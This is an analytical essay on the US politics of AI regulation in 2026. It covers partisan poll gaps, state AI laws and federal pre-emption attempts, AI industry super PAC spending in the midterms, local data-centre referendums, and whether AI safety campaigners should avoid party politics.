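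Most Democrats and most Republicans told AP-NORC that it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers, the Los Angeles Times reports. Majorities of both parties also see a high risk that AI will hack secure computers and eliminate many jobs, according to the October ABC poll in The Pulse of NH. The table adds questions from those two polls, Annenberg, YouGov and a Demand Progress poll described in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*.

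| Opinion | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | ABC, October 2026 | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | ABC, October 2026 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
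| Oppose new data centres in their area | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Big technology companies have too much influence over AI policy | Demand Progress, December 2025 | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |

On most of these questions, most Democrats and most Republicans take the same side, though the size of the majority differs between the parties. This makes it easier to pass a law than it would be if the two majorities disagreed.

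The two questions about pace show very different gaps between the parties. Between the polls, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown and Trump rejected one, which may have divided the parties. The pollsters and their samples also differ, so this explanation is only a guess. The parties may have divided over inequality too. In December 2025, Balara reported "rare bipartisan agreement", with more than four in ten in each party expecting AI to widen the income gap. Ten months later, inequality produced the largest party gap in the table, though that poll asked whether the risk was high, not just whether inequality would grow.

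The parties can also move in the same direction. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition to local data centres rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so the gap between the parties did not grow. 1,241 people took part in both of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, and opposition rose about as much among them as in the full samples, which indicates that people changed their minds.

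### China and other countries

Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call competition with China highly important, but they don't always choose it over safety. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with little regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. In both parties, more voters chose light regulation as the bigger risk (48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats) than chose strict rules. The sample was 1,000 voters, so the six-point difference between the parties could be due to chance.

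Only a minority in each party thinks the United States leads in AI. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats said it did, and more people in both parties named China.

The parties split more clearly over international cooperation on AI. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Respondents overall were split 51% to 49%.

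Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment showed no clear preference between national and international rules. This could mean that they would accept either, or that two camps with opposite preferences cancelled each other out. The Fox result suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. If so, a president who negotiates an AI treaty can't count on an indifferent public, and would need the votes of Republican senators whose own voters lean against the idea.

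### What divides legislators

State legislatures began passing AI laws before most voters had heard much about the subject. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined why some of those laws won votes from both parties and others didn't. They surveyed legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed laws passed between 2019 and 2022 through hearings, debates and votes.

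They describe four "partisan triggers", features of a proposal that can set off a party fight:

- how its supporters define the problem
- the policy tool they choose, such as a notice to consumers or a binding rule
- who takes part in the debate
- which existing area of policy the proposal gets attached to, such as policing or insurance

The triggers are easiest to see in the laws themselves.

| Law | What it did | Vote |
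|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to the public the workings of software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers who rely only on AI to choose whom to interview in person report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans opposed |
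| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing systems for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, and set interim rules | Some Republican support |

Idaho's bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. One legislator denied that racial bias of this kind existed, and a representative of the state's defence lawyers called it a theoretical problem. The Republican sponsor then argued that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. He dropped the requirement about bias but kept the one about openness, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill with no votes against.

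The sponsor also had help from the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail. Software that lets more defendants go home without bail threatens their business. Republicans tend to listen to industry, and here an established industry wanted the regulation. Few AI developers have such an obvious opponent in business, but some do, and campaigners could look for those opponents.

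Colorado's two laws offer the most useful comparison. In 2021, ten insurance associations testified against the insurance bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote, with every Republican opposed. The facial recognition bill a year later was stricter, but some Republicans who had opposed the first bill supported it. Six academics also supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. The bill covered schools as well as the police, which made it look less like another dispute about crime.

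Jacobson and colleagues call this last tactic "subsystem shopping", which means searching for the policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance. It works while an issue is too new to belong to a particular one.

### How much did legislators agree?

In the survey, 65% of legislators said it was better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than fairly easy to deal with. The parties disagreed more about remedies. Formal government regulation was the preference of 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans wanted looser oversight. Democrats were also much more likely to think the risks of police use of AI (51% against 18%) and autonomous weapons (65% against 29%) outweighed the benefits.

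The survey is better evidence of disagreement between the parties than of agreement. It went to 7,355 legislators and only 129 (about 2%) answered, and those who did may care more about AI than their colleagues. About 43 were Democrats and 84 were Republicans. By the arithmetic used above, a gap between groups this small needs to be roughly 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The differences over weapons, policing and formal regulation are that large. Chance could explain a six-point difference, but the survey could also easily have missed a real gap of ten or fifteen points.

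Local officials also seem to agree on some uses of AI more than on others. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Horowitz and Kahn, which found support in both parties for using AI to plan for natural disasters.

### Why the early agreement narrowed

Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a law that only made employers notify applicants, because it cost little and implied that using AI in hiring was fine, while Democrats could accept it as a first step towards something stronger. The agreement came under strain when somebody proposed stronger rules, as happened with the Illinois amendment in 2021.

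They give two further reasons. AI became tied to subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions, such as racial justice and consumer protection, and the developers, who had been poorly organised, learned to lobby.

This is a plausible account of what happened after 2022, but nearly all the evidence the three researchers collected themselves is from before then. They also studied only laws that passed, so their cases exclude any bill that died in a party fight. Four case studies can't show which trigger mattered most, because the laws differed in several ways. Racial discrimination, for example, also came up in the facial recognition debate, and that bill still attracted Republicans.

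None of the laws dealt with catastrophic risk. Keeping humans in control of AI is a new problem that isn't associated with either party, so if the triggers work the same way for catastrophic risk, legislators should find it easier to agree on that goal than on a large new federal agency to achieve it.

### Neither party owns AI yet

Voters don't clearly prefer either party on AI. In an NBC News poll of March 2026, reported in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), 20% thought Republicans would handle the issue better and 19% chose Democrats, while 33% said neither was doing a good job and 24% said the parties were about the same. A Republican pollster who worked on the survey called the issue "up for grabs". In Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, nearly everyone picked a party, and Democrats led by 51% to 46%. Only about half of the Democrats and half of the Republicans in the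 September AP-NORC poll thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey from early 2026 that asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. It is still a large gap, although the centre stresses how little AI has polarised people. But because the question names Trump and Harris, the answers mostly reflect opinions of them. It is more telling that 22% in each party said there would have been no difference on AI regulation, about twice the share who said so about the economy.

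Global warming is a rough guide to how wide such gaps can become. By 2021 the parties were more than 50 points apart on one of Gallup's questions about it. The AI gaps on pace, regulation and extinction now range from about 5 to 22 points. Republicans and Democrats have already swapped positions once on AI, so their positions are probably not yet fixed.

### Divisions inside each party

Republican voters are almost evenly split on AI. In the ABC poll, 51% of them said it was good for society and 47% said it was bad, and in the NBC poll 33% viewed it positively and 33% negatively. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that Republicans are also generally divided over whether government policy will ensure that AI is used appropriately, whereas most Democrats doubt that it will.

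Some of the loudest attacks on AI companies come from Trump's movement, including from his former adviser Steve Bannon. The movement's voters don't seem to share this hostility. Fox News found that 57% of Republicans who identify with MAGA viewed AI favourably, against 53% of Republicans overall, a difference too small to mean much. Republican politicians are also divided. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a Republican budget bill, after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, turned against the ban.

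Democratic voters agree more in their worry about AI than their leaders do on how to respond. In the Demand Progress poll, 56% of them wanted the party's leaders in Congress to fight Republican efforts to block state AI laws. The group called this overwhelming, though 56% is a modest majority. That week, House leader Hakeem Jeffries declined to take a position because the matter hadn't reached the leadership. California's Democrats had already split over AI safety in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill passed by the Democratic legislature to regulate the most powerful models.

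Democratic voters became more worried about AI without a clear signal from their leaders in Congress. They seem to have been reacting against Trump and the executives around him more than following their own party, although other prominent Democrats did speak out.

### Left and right in other countries

The American pattern may not apply elsewhere. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey of seven countries, people's left-right ideology was unrelated to whether they preferred safety or innovation. But this result pools all seven countries, so opposite patterns in two of them could cancel out. Pew's 2021 survey on climate change compared left and right within each of 17 countries. Only a similar comparison on AI could show whether the United States is again the exception.

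## Do worried voters get the AI laws they ask for?

Worried voters mostly don't get the AI laws they ask for from the federal government. By 1 December 2026 Congress had passed no law setting safety rules for frontier AI, the most powerful models, although 86% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted independent safety standards. Some states have passed their own safety laws, but the industry and its allies in Washington have been trying to override them for more than a year.

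### Overriding the states

Supporters of pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, came closest to succeeding in 2025, when the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI laws. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. That margin overstates how united senators were, because even Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's chief advocate, joined the majority once a compromise had collapsed and he was going to lose.

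Later attempts have done no better. The table draws on Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026), its later report *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | Result by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Add pre-emption to the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
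| December 2025 | Executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | In force, but a president can't pre-empt state law without Congress |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Recommendations only |
| June 2026 | Draft House bill with three years of pre-emption | Never became law |
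| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal to treat some state laws as already pre-empted | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill with safety duties for developers and limits on state rules | Its Democratic co-author is rewriting it |

The executive order annoyed Republicans as well as Democrats. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said such an order "can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze.

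The side with public support has won repeatedly, but only when it was trying to block something. The obstacles that stop Congress from passing an AI safety law also stopped it from banning state ones.

### What the states have passed

California passed the first major state law on frontier AI in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Connecticut passed a broad law in 2026 covering AI in employment, consumer systems and platforms used by young people. Governor Ned Lamont signed it even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had asked him to veto it.

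Colorado, by contrast, weakened its 2024 law on AI and discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Polis had had doubts about the original since he signed it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

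The AI laws in California and New York mostly require disclosure. Neither limits how fast AI is developed, so they fall short of the slowdown most Americans say they want.

### The White House Accord

The nearest thing to a national policy is a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The Associated Press reported that it commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Within a week, Trump had named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

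An outside auditor is a step towards the independent standards that voters favour. But the accord lacks Olson's selective incentives. A company that skips its audit saves money and time, and the others can't punish it. The accord may still work as long as the signatories worry more about a new law than about losing ground to each other.

### How often does a majority get its way?

American majorities often fail to get policies they want. The best-known evidence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in national policy, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. Then they compared the influence of middle-income citizens, people at the 90th percentile of income, and organised interest groups. Middle-income support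 seemed to matter when they looked at it alone, but it made almost no difference once they accounted for the other two groups.

Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, so the result depends on the few cases where they don't. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found only 185 questions on which majorities of the two groups disagreed. The rich got their way on 53% of those and the middle class on 47%, a narrow margin. Omar Bashir pointed out that Gilens and Page's statistical model explains very little of the variation in which proposals succeed. Peter Enns argued that when two groups agree this much, the middle class gets roughly the same policies whichever of them politicians listen to. Gilens and Page answer that people who get their way only because the rich happen to agree with them are lucky rather than influential.

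Income doesn't seem to be the main divide in public opinion on AI, since even the well-paid professionals in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey preferred safety to innovation.

Gilens and Page also found that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. This result doesn't depend on separating the rich from everyone else, and it suggests that the failure of a popular AI law would not be unusual in American politics. It is also early to call this one a failure, because Congress has until September 2030 if the four-year period starts with Quinnipiac's question.

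### How a popular bill dies

In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and giving whistleblowers a right to sue. A committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so the bill evidently didn't destroy his support among Republican voters.

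Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one veto point. If a federal bill had a 70% chance of getting through each of four stages (committee, House, Senate and president), and the stages were independent, its chance of becoming law would be 0.7⁴, or 24%. Real stages aren't independent, because a bill that passes the House easily usually has support in the Senate, but the example shows how a bill can be likely to pass each stage and still be unlikely to become law.

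AI safety bills are easier to block when voters don't treat the issue as a priority. A legislator who quietly lets one lapse slightly disappoints a great many people, few of whom will find out, while the firms it would regulate certainly will. Mancur Olson described this imbalance between a few large interests and a scattered public. The firms only need a delay, an exemption or one more hearing, which they can get without persuading anyone that AI is safe.

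Voters also have trouble punishing inaction if they don't think the other party would do better, and a party with no clear reputation on an issue has little to lose on it. Pew Research Center's *2026 midterms appendix additional charts* (2026) reports that in July 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 23% agreed with the Republicans and 22% with the Democrats. Only about a quarter agreed with neither party on education or on the environment. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that voters in a September New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more on AI.

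### Two networks and a lot of money

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which money from the AI industry played a large part. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate with them.

The political network Leading the Future started in August 2025. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. It argues that heavy regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should replace the states' rules. Public First began a few months later to oppose it, and argues that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that developers need binding rules soon. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit group associated with Public First, and its chief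 executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic made its donations on condition that the money not go to elections. Both networks back candidates in both parties and have donors who expect to make a lot of money from AI.

In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) adds a smaller camp that she calls AI populists. Its main committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. They object mainly to who controls AI, and they want to make it embarrassing to accept the industry's money.

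Journalists have published very different totals for all this.

| Total | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $72.3 million | Gage | Independent expenditures that AI-focused super PACs had reported to the Federal Election Commission by 6 November |
| $79 million | Stan | AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, from another tracker |
| About $117 million | NDTV Profit | Public First's own figure of over $63 million, plus at least $54 million for Leading the Future |
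| $250 million | White | AI and cryptocurrency groups together |

The largest figure, from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), is mostly crypto money. The crypto network Fairshake alone spent $166 million, according to NDTV Profit, whose two AI figures add up to the $117 million. The smallest figure covers independent expenditures, which are payments for messages that tell people to vote for or against a federal candidate. A network's own total can also include spending on issue advertising, running costs and state races. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Florida's race for governor, which federal records of congressional spending would not include. The trackers also differ in which committees they count as AI groups. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses White's tracker, while Gage uses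 one run by the publication Transformer.

These totals exclude what rich individuals gave elsewhere. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, several times as much as the AI networks combined.

### The Bores primary

Nearly a third of the two networks' recorded money went into one House primary. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran for the Democratic nomination in Manhattan and lost in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

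Leading the Future had shown that it could help beat Bores, the author of an AI law, and it presumably wanted other legislators to notice. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district didn't choose lighter regulation. Bores also had far more AI money on his side than against him, so it's hard to say that he lost because of money.

Despite the victory, the network lost some donor support. Brockman dropped a plan to give a further $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

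### Who won in November?

Of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, 41 won, with two races still uncalled. Public First won with 10 of its 17. These figures mostly reflect how the networks chose their candidates. Leading the Future spent its general-election money largely on safe seats, and it lost all three competitive races it entered.

Its biggest loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. It spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, according to published figures, on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline". Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews.

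All ten candidates targeted by the populist committees lost, and the committees claimed a perfect record. They counted 11 targets because both committees targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats, and Gage herself warns that the effect of the committees' money is hard to separate from the national swing to Democrats.

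Public First's results offer a better test, because it backed candidates from both parties on the same issue. If voters had mainly been rewarding support for AI safety, its Republicans should have done well too, but they mostly lost, while its Democrats won the competitive races. In Florida's 25th district, the networks departed from their usual alignment. Leading the Future had supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, in his primary, and Public First had backed the Republican, Scott Singer, but Moskowitz won. This is only one district, but the candidates' party mattered more there than which network had backed them, as it did nearly everywhere else.

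### One per cent or 56 per cent?

Polls of voters appear to disagree about how much AI mattered. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23%) or a "major" factor in it (33%). Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was the bottom option in his post-election survey, with 1% naming it as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

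Both can be right, because NBC's voters could call any number of things a major factor, while Buchanan's 1% had to put AI ahead of everything else. NBC also asked for the country's most important problem, but AI was not among the six choices. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* reports that the economy came first with 39% and the state of democracy second with 33%.

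An issue has to change votes to decide a race, though, and a voter can call data centres crucial but still vote as he would have anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but most of them still voted Republican. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott lost even though he had announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centres.

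The best evidence that the issue shifted votes is a survey of 1,000 adults in August, reported in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates for Congress, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. But this is only one survey, taken at a single time, and some people may have decided to vote for a Democrat first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centres, as Zaller's theory would predict.

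Trump is a more obvious explanation than AI for the Democrats' midterm victory. In NBC's exit poll, 63% of voters disapproved of him and 44% said they had voted partly to oppose him. Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory*, describes the Democrats' voters as united against Trump but split on the issues that matter most. The issue of AI probably helped some Democrats, most plausibly in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown made data centres a central part of his campaign against Husted. But crypto groups spent more than $64 million to beat Brown, which gave voters a second reason to resent tech money. Nobody has separated these effects.

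If enough legislators believe that their colleagues lost their seats because of AI, they may vote for regulation even if the belief is wrong. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, concluded that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where the party needed it to.

### Forty out of forty-one

On data centres voters could skip the legislature, and there they got what they wanted. Opponents won 40 of 41 local contests across ten states. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or objected to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. (Some accounts describe statewide bans in Ohio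 and elsewhere, but the measures were local.)

A local measure doesn't have to pass a committee or a Senate or survive a veto, so the contrast with Congress supports the view that veto points matter. The comparison is imperfect, though, because local measures tend to come up where people are already angry about a project, and a town that refuses a building can usually expect the company to build somewhere else.

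These votes were also not mainly about the dangers of AI. When the August survey asked people to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Earlier polls had not shown how much of the opposition came from fear of AI. This first evidence suggests that it is a real but minor part.

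### The industry's case

The companies have a better argument than their election results suggest. A developer trains one large model and sells it in every state. If California forbids something, the developer will probably change the model for everybody, so Californian legislators end up governing people who can't vote them out. According to the CCIA, states considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. A large company can hire lawyers to keep up with them, but a new one may not be able to.

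Delay does harm too. Patients who would have benefited from a better drug don't know that a rule held it up, so they don't complain to pollsters. The CCIA's economist estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it tax revenue from faster adoption of AI (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). As states pass more laws, Congress will find it harder to replace them.

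There are also objections to basing AI laws on polls. Answers change with the wording of the questions, and many respondents admit they know hardly anything about AI. Following public opinion may also do harm, as fear of nuclear power may have left the country burning more coal. Elected legislators are supposed to study issues that voters don't have time for, and sometimes to vote against what voters want.

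National rules seem right for frontier AI, because a catastrophe would cross state borders and a state that pays for prevention gets only a small share of the benefit. This reasoning, which the industry seldom gives, supports a strong federal law, but the first attempts to pre-empt state laws offered almost no federal law in their place. The main complaint against the 2025 ban was that "you can't preempt something with nothing", according to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank.

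The patchwork of state laws is also less of a problem for frontier models than for hiring software. Utah's failed bill and the FRONTIER Act both apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold California and New York also use. Only a few very rich companies reach it. The $600 billion estimate is weak evidence because it rests on the CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Polls are a poor guide to the details of a statute, but majorities have favoured more regulation across many different question wordings, so legislators can conclude that most people want it.

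### The next Congress

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027. An AI safety law would therefore need four Republican senators to reach the usual 60 votes. If Trump vetoed it, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

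Congress has acted faster on issues close to AI safety than on AI safety itself. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. House leaders of both parties want the year-end defence bill to limit chip sales to China. These measures address household bills and rivalry with China, which concerned members of both parties long before rogue AI did.

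Proposals on frontier models range widely. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The more modest FRONTIER Act provides for independent audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". Eleven members of Congress from both parties have co-sponsored it.

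The bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, now wants it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, leaving stricter ones in place. That is closer to what voters say they want, and it removes much of what the industry hoped to gain from a deal. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. She can probably still pass the bill in the House, but it would reach the Senate without the Republican whose support might have helped to find the other four.

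## Should campaigners for AI safety keep out of party politics?

Like Lori Trahan with her Republican co-author, campaigners for AI safety have to choose between waiting for the Republican Party and going ahead without it. Democrats, who are about to take over Congress, have begun to attack AI companies, but Donald Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Some campaigners want to stop AI safety from becoming either party's cause. Others think campaigners for a popular cause should accept any champion they can get.

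### The case for staying out

A party can usually stop a law without a majority, using 41 senators or a president's veto. Between 1980 and the late 2010s, one party held the House, the Senate and the presidency at once only about a quarter of the time. If Republicans came to oppose AI safety as firmly as they oppose climate policy, they could block federal action for years, even after losing elections.

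Jeffrey Heninger draws on his history of environmentalism to advise other movements, including AI safety. He mainly recommends making allies in both parties by getting to know congressional staff and think-tank analysts on each side. He thinks campaigners should keep trying even after one side's support has started to weaken. As late as 1995, he notes, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism, so environmentalists might still have won over some of the others.

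Heninger also warns against proposing a badly designed bill and losing, and against taking up allies' other causes. He advises campaigners to keep factual claims separate from policy demands, because people who dislike the policy may otherwise reject the facts. He favours local campaigns, since local politics is less partisan and produces unusual partnerships. The 2026 votes on data centres support this, as they went much the same way in Democratic and Republican areas. Heninger admits that it is risky to draw too many lessons from one movement, and the evidence that environmentalists could have kept Republicans on their side is thin.

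*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more narrowly that campaigners should give up "hobby politics", meaning any politics the cause doesn't require. They couldn't avoid politics altogether, since they want licensing rules and treaties. The essay imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035, but who posts prolifically about zoning reform between television appearances. People would reasonably wonder how worried she was about the asteroid. The essay recommends that organisations endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety itself, and that people who speak publicly for the cause keep their other opinions to themselves. It also says the movement should deliberately cultivate champions on the left and the right.

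One reader replied that avoiding the left had been the real mistake. In this reader's view, people who worried about AI but lacked the left's suspicion of business went to work for AI companies and helped speed up the race. The essayist answered that the left is an awkward ally for people who think AI might kill everyone, because much of the left thinks AI doesn't work. The essayist added that Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis are already worried about AI.

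Campaigners lose very little by keeping quiet about zoning, so the advice to do so is probably sound. But it doesn't cover what they should do when a party takes up their cause without being asked.

### The case for partisan champions

The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the fear of partisanship is mistaken, at least for an issue as prominent and popular as regulating AI companies is now. In his post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (30 November 2026), he argues that a politician who embraces a popular measure looks better without making the measure look worse.

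He gives several examples. Trump backed down on tariffs, and on deploying federal immigration agents in Minneapolis, after fierce partisan criticism. Republican attacks on Joe Biden's unpopular handling of the border didn't make Biden want looser controls. When the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wingers said online that they couldn't stand him but agreed with him.

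Lovely also argues that Trump may be the only person who could freeze frontier AI development by himself, and that persuading him will probably require making the issue much more prominent. Many of the people with the largest audiences are partisan. He also wants to fund right-wing groups that worry about AI, and doubts that many groups would refuse money because the donor also funds the other side.

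Another argument for accepting partisanship is that it will come anyway, because American parties fight over almost anything voters care about. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports signs of this in an analysis of 21 possible Democratic candidates for president. Between January and mid-October 2026, their mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases. But Reset Tech, a group that campaigns for tech regulation, commissioned the analysis. The press releases also dealt most often with data centres and phone bans in schools, so the Democrats' growing interest in technology does not necessarily extend to the risk of catastrophe.

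Some people who expect a party fight over AI would rather stay out of it, keep AI out of the headlines for as long as possible, and pass what laws they can in the meantime.

### Does one party's support repel the other?

Lovely's examples are too few, and too carefully chosen, to prove his rule. The tariffs are also a poor guide to AI. Share and bond prices fell sharply before Trump suspended most of his new tariffs in April 2025, so investors and Democrats were pushing him in the same direction. Investors would probably oppose a freeze on AI development, and Lovely himself expects it to be "exceedingly difficult" to get Trump to do something he thinks is bad for the stock market.

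Evidence about ordinary voters gives his argument more support. Opposition to local data centres rose among Republicans during 2026 even as Democrats campaigned on the issue. In Rachel Myrick's experiment on China, a warning from Trump neither persuaded Democrats nor turned them against its message. The Kyoto debate is a counterexample, since strong Republicans moved away from Bill Clinton's position, but the treaty meant accepting costs for a distant benefit. So a Democratic label probably won't put Republicans off a measure they already want.

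Linking a cause to one party may put off politicians in the other, even when their voters support it. In 2013 polls found that large majorities in both parties supported background checks on gun buyers, but a bill to extend them, sponsored by a Democrat and a Republican, still failed in the Senate. The president's opponents in Congress have a reason to vote against a measure their own voters like, because a well-known success helps the president's party. The political scientist Frances Lee has found that Congress divides more along party lines on an issue when a president champions it.

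If Trump championed an AI safety law in 2027 or later, Republicans would have a reason to follow him and Democrats a reason to deny him the credit. But Democrats have long voted for arms treaties that Republican presidents signed, so a law associated with Trump might get through the Senate more easily than the same law associated with a Democrat.

A party can seldom legislate alone, so it can seldom ignore its opponents. In every Congress from 1973 to 2016, new laws had the support of more than 71% of the minority party's members, on average, when they first passed the House. For landmark laws the average was 66%. These figures hardly changed as the parties became more polarised. They exclude bills that failed, so they can't show that seeking votes from both parties improves a bill's chances.

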